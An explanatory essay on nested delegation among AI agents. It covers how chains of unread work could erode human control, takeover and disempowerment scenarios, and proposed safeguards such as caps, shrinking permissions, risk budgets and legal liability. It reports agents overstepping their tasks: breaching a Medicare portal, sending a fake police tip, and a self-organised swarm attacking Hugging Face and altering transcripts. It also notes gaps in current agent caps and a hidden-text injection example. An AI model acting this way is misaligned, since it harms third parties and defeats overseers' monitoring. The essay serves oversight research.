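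A chain of five steps can look less likely than it is if the steps share a cause. If each step had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. But suppose there is a 50% chance of fierce competition, and each step has a 90% chance with it and a 10% chance without it. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5, or about 30%. These numbers are invented, and the example shows only that someone who doubts the chain should check whether one pressure could make all the steps more likely.

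### How well the steps hold up

The first step has the best support. For example, the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take a person far longer to read than it took the agents to write. But supervision still takes people little effort when a computer can do the checking, so the step fails for proofs and any other work with a precise, correct specification.

There is good evidence for the second step in software, where the teams at OpenAI and StrongDM stopped reading most of their code and checked it with tests and agent reviewers instead. There is much less evidence from other fields.

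A small amount of unread work is enough to start the third step. Suppose people have checked 90% of a company's documents and each new document draws on five earlier ones. The chance that people have checked all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. If each of those five drew on five others, the chance that people have checked all 30 is 0.9^30, or 4%.

In the AI Village, a long-running experiment, 27 agents share a group chat and pursue common goals. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes how these agents keep their memories as summaries. After enough rounds of summarising, a conclusion remains but the doubts about it are lost, and other agents may base decisions on it. The agents also write guides and records that their successors rarely open. These are field observations, not a controlled test, but they are consistent with the experiments on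 summaries of summaries described earlier.

The fourth step depends largely on how soon people find a problem. Suppose two new pieces of work build on each piece in the week after it is finished, and none do later. Someone who finds a mistake in the original after one week has three pieces to redo, including the original. After twelve weeks, there are 2^13 − 1, or 8,191. Real work overlaps more than this, so the total would be lower, and programmers can restore an old version of a program in seconds. But it is harder to undo contracts that other companies have signed because of the program.

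On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano discussed the extreme case, in which people have delegated the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the system they had created could stop them from reversing course. People would depend on the agents even if every agent were perfectly obedient, but they would be stopped from reversing course only if the agents resisted.

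The fifth step doesn't necessarily follow from the other four. People who never read a timetable will still hear about its mistakes from customers stranded in Belgrade. Mistakes go uncorrected for long only if their effects are hard to see or nobody connects the effects with the cause.

### How long two incidents went unnoticed

Two incidents in 2026 show how long an AI company can overlook what its own agent has done. In June, an internal OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder.

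| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company knew | By 12 August, 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company told those affected | 10 September, another 29 days later | 7 October, another 9 days later |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises the government documents that give the Medicare dates. OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. So about a third of the 83 days passed after OpenAI had found the problem, and slow human organisations added further delay.

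OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. It is unclear whether the agent hacked anything. The news site The Record examined archived copies of the portal for *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) and found that the portal's own code may have directed visitors to the data.

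The police tip came from a test in which Claude had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip in its logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). Police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They still criticised Anthropic for the two-month delay (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

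As far as the published accounts show, each incident involved a single agent that spawned no subagents. The incidents are therefore evidence that companies may detect problems late, but not that nested delegation causes the delay. With a delegation tree, the companies would probably have had more transcripts to search, but nobody has measured how much longer that would take.

A third incident, in July, involved many agents but again no delegation tree. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another through a hidden message board and formed a hierarchy. When the agent that had created the board ran low on computing budget, it handed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others. About 700 joined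 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the breach only afterwards and blamed poor monitoring and alarms.

Nobody had designed this chain of command, so limits on spawning would not have prevented it. The outside investigators had such a large record to examine that they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The agents under investigation had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined.

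Anthropic had a similar experience when it searched its own logs for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, which used AI and covered about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

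Reading all 481 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 20,000 working years, and reading only the flagged ones would take 383. People can search agents' work on this scale only with the help of other agents. Using agents this way makes late detection less likely, but people then have to trust the agents that do the searching.

The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected before the summer of 2026, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if anyone had applied it. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it was in the spring, because the Hugging Face case involved altered transcripts.

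### Losing control without a scheming model

A *scheming* model secretly pursues its own aims and behaves well mainly so that people won't stop it. Several well-known accounts of how AI could take control don't depend on scheming, though many people assume it is the only way this could happen.

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) concerns goals that are easy to measure. A machine can learn by trial and error to win votes for a candidate, because votes are easy to count. It can't learn this way to help voters decide who would create the society they want, because no quick result shows whether it has succeeded. Christiano expects AI to make people much better at the first kind of task, so that society increasingly pursues what it can measure. For example, police might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it.

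People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complex, choosing the measures would become too hard for people, and they would delegate that as well. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

The tour operator's agents could fail this way without hidden motives. A parent agent judges its subagents by ratings on the day of booking, the subagents learn what raises those ratings, and the trips slowly get worse. Nested delegation adds more layers where an agent can replace what the customer wants with something easier to count.

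Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, emphasizes competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which software first helps managers and then replaces them. The most automated companies negotiate and produce faster, so the others must automate too or fall behind. Companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without anyone outside it. They stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.

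Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts are little help, because goods are cheap and competition law mainly covers harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the web of companies too much to shut it down. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

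Critch retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers and use coding software to create negotiating software, which is close to agents spawning agents. In another, banks keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. The ending stays the same, and Critch concludes that making any one system or company safe may not be enough. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and that person soon rejoins them.

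Competition alone doesn't produce this ending. A company whose AI faithfully served its owners could automate just as fully and produce almost as efficiently, and it would have no reason to use up their drinking water. The ending also requires either AI with somewhat wrong aims that the owners can't detect, or owners who each see the danger but would fall behind their rivals if they held back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from companies to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI does more of that work, these institutions can function while responding less to what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, has less to fear from a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose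 their influence this way without any single breakthrough in AI.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Law consider what happens when agents belong to different owners. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten go on and return with the catch, so fewer captains will heed the next warning. Laws and reputations discourage people from acting like the ten, but agents have few equivalents so far. Bariach and Law fear that careful agents will lose out to careless ones, and they want as much investment in the rules between agents as in the agents themselves. A company that makes its delegation trees pause for human approval is at the same disadvantage as the ninety boats if its rivals don't do the same.

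All four accounts are arguments, not forecasts from data. They differ on the cause, so they also differ on the remedy. Better measurement would help with Christiano's first problem but wouldn't reduce the competition that Critch describes. A treaty to slow the race would do little about an agent that optimises the wrong rating.

### What a scheming model would add

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes models with aims of their own. Developers train a model by keeping whatever performs well, and a model seeking influence would perform well in order to gain more responsibility. If people then gave more power to models that seemed honest, they would also reward models that only appeared honest. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking models, but thought it "very plausible" that they would emerge by default.

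In this version, the models stay useful until people can no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a large cyberattack might then set off a series of failures, and the models would have no further reason to cooperate. People might also lose control without a visible disaster. Military leaders could give an order one day and find that an automated army ignores it.

Scheming would make two steps of the chain much more dangerous. People who stopped reading intermediate work would miss deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes, and a system that aimed to stay in place would try to make itself hard to remove. Delegation could help a scheming root agent by letting it split a harmful job among many subagents, none of which could see the whole. But it would also create more transcripts and more agents that might not behave as the schemer planned.

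Both parts of Christiano's post assume that AI spreads widely before things go wrong. If a takeover came within a few years, the economy would have little time to become dependent on systems that nobody understands. He wrote that if progress was very fast, the same problems would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

### Why people might stay in control

People already depend on work that they don't understand. Ministers don't read every file in their ministries, and a bank's directors never see most of its loans, but they keep a fair amount of control through budgets, audits, and the power to dismiss people. Airline passengers rely on thousands of engineers, none of whom could build the whole aircraft, and flying is still very safe. On this view, step 3 describes a situation that has long been normal.

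The best-known sceptical work is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into specifying and supervising AI's work. If enough people do, the second step of the chain fails.

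They add that companies have commercial reasons to keep control. A business can't make money for long from a system that behaves unpredictably, and it may have to pay for any damage. Waymo, a cautious maker of self-driving cars, has outlasted rivals with worse safety records. The tour operator would lose customers if its agents kept sending people to locked guesthouses.

The 2026 incidents partly support the sceptics. The companies found the breach and the false tip, the harm was small, and institutions responded. Australia set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. People usually learn to control a technology this way, by having small accidents first. But Christiano argues in his post that people who deal well with small failures may never have the medium-sized one that would make them prepare for a large one.

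The gradual accounts have also drawn criticism from inside the debate about AI risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Its progress could be interrupted, because people who lose their jobs or influence can strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to buy, and a badly disrupted economy might not be able to pay for the next generation of AI. Critch would answer that countries that slow down fall behind, so the strength of this objection depends on how well countries can coordinate.

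The sceptics' most important claim is that adoption will be slow, because that would give people time to correct anything else that goes wrong. The AI Futures Project objects in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and officials already consult chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. Removing a safeguard can also be much faster than redesigning a factory. The organisations in JumpCloud's survey that stopped requiring human review of high-risk AI actions did so within six months.

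The two camps partly agree on the practical question. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with some of their critics, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems should not be in charge of critical systems.

Liability and competition work well against faults that somebody notices, such as a locked door. Customers can't complain about a risk they have never heard of, and the Australian government and the Philadelphia police learned of the incidents from the company responsible. Competition can even favour a hidden fault, as it would if hospitals chose among the sepsis programs by price alone.

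### How far agents resemble an organisation

Nested agents resemble firms and states in how information flows. Managers and root agents both work from summaries, and their instructions lose detail as they are passed down. Some of the same remedies apply, such as random audits and requiring one person to request a payment and another to approve it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) suggests borrowing from markets, where different institutions hold different powers. But he expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

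In two respects, agents are easier to control than employees. No company could read every conversation its staff had last year, but Anthropic could scan 481 million transcripts. People can also stop an agent and run it again from an earlier point, which they can't do with an employee.

The comparison with a firm is weaker on variety and speed. A firm's employees have different backgrounds, so one may spot what the others miss, while subagents often run on the same model and share its mistakes. A harness can also start a thousand agents in minutes, whereas a firm needs months to hire and train a thousand people, which gives auditors time to keep up.

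Employees also have lives outside the firm. They can go to prison for what they do at work, and they can resign or talk to a journalist, so a secret is hard to keep among 1,200 of them. Of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Developers might be able to train agents to report such incidents, but nobody had to design that habit into human employees.

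Every firm and state so far has needed people to carry out its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues fear losing this dependence, which has limited both bad managers and bad rulers. If a tour operator's drivers refuse to take a dangerous mountain road, the company has to change the route. If software drives the buses, someone outside the company has to object, and that person would first have to find out about the road.

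## What limits could keep people in charge, and who answers for the work?

Some limits work even if nobody notices a problem. A harness can block new agents, stop one that has run too long, or end a job that has used up its budget. Makers of coding agents already offer such caps, mainly to control costs. Researchers have proposed further limits on what each subagent may do, and one prominent critic wants to ban large groups of agents.

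### Caps in current products

| What the cap limits | Examples | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | One layer in Codex, three in Claude Code, five in OpenClaw | Long chains of handovers | One very wide layer |
| Agents running at once | Three or six in OpenAI's developer interfaces, six in Codex, 20 in Claude Code | Sudden bursts that overload a machine | A large total over time |
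| Total number of agents | 1,000 per workflow in Claude Code | Endless loops | Starting another workflow |
| Time | 30 minutes per subagent in Codex's batch mode | Agents that get stuck | Harm that takes seconds |
| Spending | An amount the user sets in Codex | Surprise bills | Harm that costs almost nothing |

These limits change quickly. Anthropic allowed five layers of nested subagents when it introduced them on 9 June 2026, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*. By late November, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* listed a default of three. The Codex figures for depth, simultaneous agents and time come from OpenAI's guide for Codex users as it stood in June.

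A cap on simultaneous agents still allows a large total. If 20 agents run at once and each takes three minutes, 400 can finish in an hour. In Claude Code, the cap also doesn't stop a finished subagent from resuming, so more than 20 can end up running. The cap doesn't apply in "ultracode" sessions, where Claude plans a large multi-agent job for every substantial task. Those jobs have their own limits of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, according to Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*.

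Time limits have a similar gap. Codex's batch mode starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet and by default gives each 30 minutes. A sheet with 600 rows, processed six at a time, could keep agents busy for 50 hours without any of them exceeding its limit.

A token cap does limit the whole job. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a 50,000-token budget shared by a parent agent and its subagents. When the budget runs out, the parent has to write its answer from whatever the subagents have finished. If the agent checking visa rules hasn't reported by then, the couple may get a plan without that check. Token use is also a poor measure of danger, because an email that cancels a hotel booking takes only a few dozen tokens.

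Some of Claude Code's controls rely less on numerical limits. For a large job, Claude can write a script, called a workflow, that starts the subagents. Before the workflow runs, Claude Code shows an approval request, and a person can review the planned phases or read the whole script. Anthropic says this request does not appear when another program runs Claude Code with no person present. In that case, permission rules, an automatic classifier or the other program can approve the workflow.

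Claude Code also prevents agents from approving things on a person's behalf. If the route agent told its subagent that the couple had agreed to a bus, that message would not count as approval for a pending purchase. A message from Claude can restart a subagent that Claude stopped, but not one that a person stopped.

### Delegating only what somebody can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a much more complete system. It proposes that an agent should decide how to check a piece of work before handing it out. If the result would be too vague, costly or complicated to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until every piece can be checked by an existing method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

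The task "Plan the journey from Vienna to Istanbul" would fail this requirement. The route agent could split it into smaller tasks, such as finding a train for each leg and adding up the fares. A program could then check each train against the official timetable and redo the addition.

Splitting a task can also hide a problem that exists only when the parts are combined. The late train to Belgrade and the guesthouse with the locked door, for example, would each pass a separate check. Other tasks stay vague however finely an agent splits them. No test can establish whether the couple would enjoy a third night in Sofia, and Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to give repeated feedback on matters of taste.

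Once a task is small enough, the delegating agent and the subagent agree on the subagent's role, its resources, how often it reports and what evidence it must supply. As in the contract nets of 1980, the subagent could turn the job down, and it would have to if it couldn't supply the evidence.

### Permissions that shrink

In the DeepMind proposal, a parent agent can pass on only the permissions that a subtask needs, and never more than it has itself. The couple's tree might look like this:

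| Agent | What it can read | What it can book | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root agent | Everything the couple provided | Trains and rooms | 6,000 euros |
| Route agent | Travel dates and preferences | Trains | 2,500 euros |
| Agent for the eastern half | Dates and public timetables | Nothing | 0 euros |

A web page might contain hidden text instructing any agent that reads it to buy an expensive bus ticket. The agent for the eastern half might follow the instruction, but it cannot pay. If it started a hundred subagents, none of them could pay either.

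Tomašev and colleagues would enforce this with digital tokens. A token might let its holder read one folder and do nothing else. An agent can add restrictions before passing the token on but cannot remove any. If a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system can cancel the tokens throughout that part of the tree.

A subagent can still do damage within its permissions, for example by recommending the wrong train. Narrow permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent can read the couple's passport scans, another can send email, and the two can exchange messages, then together they can leak the scans.

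Products often pass permissions down to subagents without reducing them. One OpenAI developer interface gives every agent in the tree the same tools. OpenAI's newer interface for hosted agents lets subagents share the main agent's files and inherit its connections to outside services, including the login credentials. Codex also passes on permission choices the user makes during a session. If the user has turned off approval requests, new subagents start without them too, even if their own configuration is stricter.

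Claude Code users can restrict a subagent to a short list of tools, or add a script that inspects each command before it runs. In Anthropic's example, a subagent may read a database, and a script blocks commands that would change it. These limits are close to what Tomašev and colleagues propose, but someone has to set them up for each kind of subagent.

### Records of who delegated what

A person who finds the bus in the itinerary would want to know which agent chose it and what instructions that agent had received. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of every handover, with digital signatures so that no agent can later deny its part.

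They would also use signatures to check work. The agent for the eastern half submits its plan, and the route agent checks it and signs a statement saying so. The root agent then checks the route agent's own work and the signed statement, but not the eastern plan. This saves a lot of work because each agent deals only with the level below it.

Having higher agents check signatures instead of the work also gives up some protection, because a signature proves who approved something but not that the approval was careful. Suppose a leaf agent at depth 4 makes a mistake, and each of the four agents above it would have an 80% chance of catching it by checking the work. If all four checked independently, the mistake would get through 0.2^4 = 0.16% of the time. If only the parent checked the work and the other three checked signatures, it would get through 20% of the time.

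OpenAI's interfaces already provide part of such a record. One names each subagent by its place in the tree, such as "/root/reviewer/tester". The interface for hosted agents lets developers trace any command to the agent that ran it. Its live feed can leave out the text of messages between agents, but developers can look up each subagent's saved history afterwards.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it in the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. The first option makes sense only if a company or insurer will pay for the agent's liabilities, since software has no money of its own. The second brings back the pauses that companies have a financial reason to eliminate.

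### Keeping work for people

People lose skills when they supervise machines, so the same proposal suggests occasionally giving them tasks that an agent could have done, to keep them able to judge such work. Beginners would get tasks slightly beyond their ability, and agents would help them less as they improved. Experts might have to write down their reasons for approving something.

If the tour operator kept 40 of its 2,000 trips for human planners, at one working day each, it would pay for 40 days of work that agents could have done over the weekend. A rival that left every trip to agents would have lower costs. Tomašev and colleagues see the same pressure on safety checks in general, so they want rules requiring some checks for sensitive work such as payments and health data. They also worry that poorer users might not be able to afford careful checking.

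*Intelligent AI Delegation* contains no experiments, but other research supports some of its parts. Formal verification has let people trust proofs that nobody has read, and putting lost constraints back into handovers stopped agents from breaking them in one set of tests. Programmers used tokens with added restrictions before language models could act as agents. This evidence does not show that the parts would work together in a large tree, or that reserving a few tasks for people would preserve their skills.

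The standards that agents use would have to change as well. Tomašev and colleagues note that MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to grant only part of a tool's abilities. A2A, which lets agents assign one another tasks, accepts a task marked as complete without further checks. The payment standard AP2 comes closer to what is needed, because the person or agent delegating a purchase can sign an authorisation that limits the amount.

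### A budget for irreversible harm

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but even permitted actions carry some risk, and many small risks can add up. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a limit on the total risk. The person sets this limit for the whole job, for example a 1% chance of causing a particular kind of disaster, and the agents have to share it.

A parent with a risk budget B can keep an amount s for its own actions and give amounts B₁, B₂ and so on to its subagents, as long as

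s + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B.

Suppose the root agent has a risk budget of 1%. It keeps 0.2% for its own payments and gives 0.3% to the route agent and 0.5% to the lodging agent. If the lodging agent has 25 non-refundable rooms to book, it can allow each booking a risk of 0.02%. If it hands some of the bookings to a subagent, it must also give the subagent part of its 0.5%, so the total stays at 1% however many layers the tree has.

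This works because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If a risk budget of 1% is split evenly across 100 irreversible actions, each action can have a risk of 0.01%. The rule holds even if the failures have a common cause, whereas the earlier voting calculations hold only if agents fail independently.

Copying the 1% risk budget to each of the 100 actions, instead of dividing it among them, would raise the chance of at least one disaster to as much as 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, if the failures were independent.

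Wang deducts from the risk budget only when an agent receives the power to do something irreversible. Until then, an agent can work in a *sandbox*, a closed environment from which it can't cause the disaster in question. It can start subagents there without using the budget, though they still cost money to run. A separate piece of software, the governor, decides whether to grant each request for real power. An agent can't approve its own request, and a person's approval doesn't exempt a request from the budget.

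In a simulation, Wang compared charging a parent agent for every subagent at the start with charging only for the subagent whose solution it used. The budget was 5%, and each charge was 1%. Charging at the start limited the parent to five candidate solutions, of which it used one. Charging only for the one it used let it generate 14 candidates and raised the average value of the result, after computing costs, by about 6%. The candidates were random numbers, not the work of real agents, so the simulation illustrates the accounting but does not test safety.

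### Why risky trees must not keep growing

Wang also calculates what happens in a tree without a shared budget, where agents with real power can pass it on to their subagents. The outcome depends on how many subagents, on average, each agent with power passes it to. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster anywhere in the tree.

| Subagents given power, on average | If each powerful agent has a 0.5% risk | If each has a 0.001% risk |
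|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% | About 0.4% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% | 51.1% |

If each powerful agent spawns an average of 0.6 other powerful agents, the chain of powerful agents soon dies out, and making each agent safer makes the whole tree safer by about the same factor. If the average is 1.4, there is about a 51% chance that the chain never ends. If it never ends, a disaster is eventually certain, even if each agent is 500 times safer.

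The model assumes that the tree of agents can grow without limit and that agents fail independently. Real trees eventually stop growing, and a cap on depth would stop this one. In practice, the model implies that an agent can start three subagents in a sandbox without setting off this kind of growth, as long as fewer than one of the three, on average, receives real power.

### Who estimates the risks

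The budget guarantees safety only if each estimate is at least as high as the real risk. Wang assumes such estimates but does not show how to obtain them.

Estimates this small require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a kind of action goes wrong less than 0.01% of the time, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the requests that agents make in practice, and those requests may change whenever a developer updates the model.

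An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for the actions an agent selects. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half have a 0.02% risk. A monitor might assign every request the average risk of 0.01%. But if parent agents handle the easy cases themselves and pass on only the difficult ones, every request that reaches the monitor has a 0.02% risk. A hundred such actions would have a combined risk of up to 2%, twice the budget.

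The sandbox also has to keep the agents inside it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be contained, so agents that seem to be only exploring may be able to do real harm.

The people best placed to make the estimates often have reasons to make them low. A model's developer knows the most about it but wants customers to use it, and the company running the agents saves money whenever it skips a human check. An insurer that had to pay for disasters would have a reason to be careful, but it would have few past cases to work from so far. Wang leaves it to the person or company operating the agents to define what counts as a disaster, set the permissions and decide whether to use the system at all. Customers might disagree with that definition, for example if a tour operator counted a lost deposit as a disaster but a ruined holiday as an inconvenience.

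### Should large swarms be illegal?

Davenport's simpler answer, from September 2026, is to outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport argues that agents need a human in the loop and that nobody can keep track of more than perhaps ten. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Davenport cites OpenAI agents that attacked the software-sharing site RubyGems and criminals who use groups of agents to find targets and build malware.

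The advantages of limiting the number of agents are that a company can count the agents it starts and nobody has to estimate a probability of 0.01%. Davenport also cites a Google DeepMind article that draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. The article treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for managing them together. DeepMind's researchers hope that agents will monitor one another but admit that how to do this is an unsolved problem. Davenport concludes that people have to do the monitoring, which limits how many agents there can be.

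The main objection to a ban is that harm does not depend much on the number of agents. Single agents got into the Medicare portal and sent the false murder tip, while about 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes produced a proof that a computer could check. A ban would have stopped the proof but neither incident. It would also have stopped the 45 agents that found 266 security flaws in open-source software, and criminals could ignore it.

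A swarm is also hard to define. OpenAI meant the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work separately, so a law against deliberately organising large groups would not have covered them. A law that counted all the agents a company runs at once would cover them, but it would also ban any popular product, because thousands of customers may use it at the same time. A company could get around a limit of ten agents by running one batch of ten after another.

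Combining Davenport's limit with Wang's distinction would avoid some of these problems. A law could allow any number of agents in a sandbox but limit how many can act on the outside world before a person has reviewed their work. It would permit the 10,000 mathematicians' helpers but not a group of 700 agents with access to other people's computers. Regulators would still have to make sure the sandboxes were secure, which is harder than counting agents.

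### Who answers for a subagent

People have long delegated work to others who delegate it further, and the law has rules for this. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006, is the American Law Institute's summary of the US rules, which isn't legislation but is often relied on by courts.

Section 3.15 deals with subagents. Suppose the couple hire Marta, a human travel agent, and Marta hires a guide in Belgrade to arrange part of the trip. Marta needs authority to appoint the guide. If she has it, the guide acts for both Marta and the couple, and Marta is responsible to the couple for what the guide does, including any mistakes.

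The rule does not apply directly to software, because an agent in this sense has to be a person or an organisation. The commentary in the *Restatement*, which predates systems that write one another's instructions, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways. The couple's root agent therefore can't owe them anything for the route agent's mistake. Responsibility falls on people and companies, which might include the couple, the business that sold the service and the developer of the model. How they share it depends on contracts, consumer law and product liability.

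Tomašev and colleagues would apply the human rule to agents, making each one liable to the agent above it for all the work done below it. This would work in a market where a different company runs each agent, because a company can pay compensation and then try to recover the money from its own supplier. Inside one harness, the same company runs every agent, so claims between agents would be meaningless.

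Requiring someone to authorise further delegation is still useful. Marta's clients would expect to know whether she planned to hand their trip to someone else. A person using Claude Code may have authorised three layers of subagents just by leaving a default setting unchanged.

### The duty to provide human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and running critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to trust automatic output too much.

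Article 14 requires oversight to fit the risk, the system's independence and the setting. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each step, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The rules are stricter for identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

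Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that used a tree of 156 agents to screen job applicants would therefore need a supervisor who understood what the agents were doing, not just one who could stop them. The Act does not limit the number of agents or the depth of delegation, so it is unclear how much of the tree one person would have to follow.

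Many delegation trees fall outside Article 14 because their tasks, such as planning a holiday or writing a web browser, aren't high-risk uses. Under the original law, the article's duties would start to apply to most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 already binds a company depends on the outcome of that proposal and on the kind of system the company uses.

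### Blame without control

Requiring a human overseer can backfire if the overseer has no real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the overseer can become a *moral crumple zone*, a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the overseer absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

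Suppose the tour operator has one planner approve all 2,000 trips over two eight-hour days, which gives her about 29 seconds for each. When a couple arrive to find their guesthouse locked, the record lists her as the approver, although she did not have time to compare the train times with the guesthouse's closing time. The operator can still say that a trained professional reviewed every trip.

More requests for approval would make the planner's position worse. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine work through and slowing people down only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for example by asking for a written reason. The tour operator could also test whether its planner has any real control by adding a few itineraries with known faults and counting how many she catches. If she misses most of them at 29 seconds each, her approval does little to catch faults, and the company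 should not be able to blame her for the next locked door.

### Can a swarm be responsible for what it does?

Sometimes no individual seems to deserve the blame. Each agent may have followed its instructions, the user may have asked for something reasonable, and the developer may have tested the model carefully. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview about swarms, the philosopher Christian List calls such cases "responsibility gaps" and points out that companies have long created them too. The law responded by treating the company itself as a legal person that can owe compensation, even when no employee or director is personally liable.

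List argues that some groups are agents in their own right. A group agent must have some representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, even if it moves in a striking pattern.

A group that does better than any of its members is not necessarily an agent either. List describes a study of multiple-choice exams by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who invented an "aggregate student" that always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better than the real ones on average, but the class had no shared goal and did not act together. Similarly, three subagents that vote on an answer can be more reliable than one without forming a group agent.

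A delegation tree comes closer to meeting the conditions. The couple's tree has a goal, keeps information about trains and rooms, and can book them. The Hugging Face agents also came closer once they had a message board, a hierarchy and a common target. But a tree could meet all three conditions and still lack much of what makes it reasonable to hold a company responsible, such as money, a lasting identity and a reason to care about a penalty.

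A court can at least take a company's assets, but List asks how anyone could punish an AI system. Governments could require each swarm to have its own funds or insurance. Argentina's government is already considering legal status for companies run by AI, as Franklin mentions in the interview. This could help victims get compensation, but it could also give businesses a new way to avoid paying. The tour operator might assign all its bookings to a separate AI-run company with 1,000 euros in the bank and tell stranded customers to sue that company.

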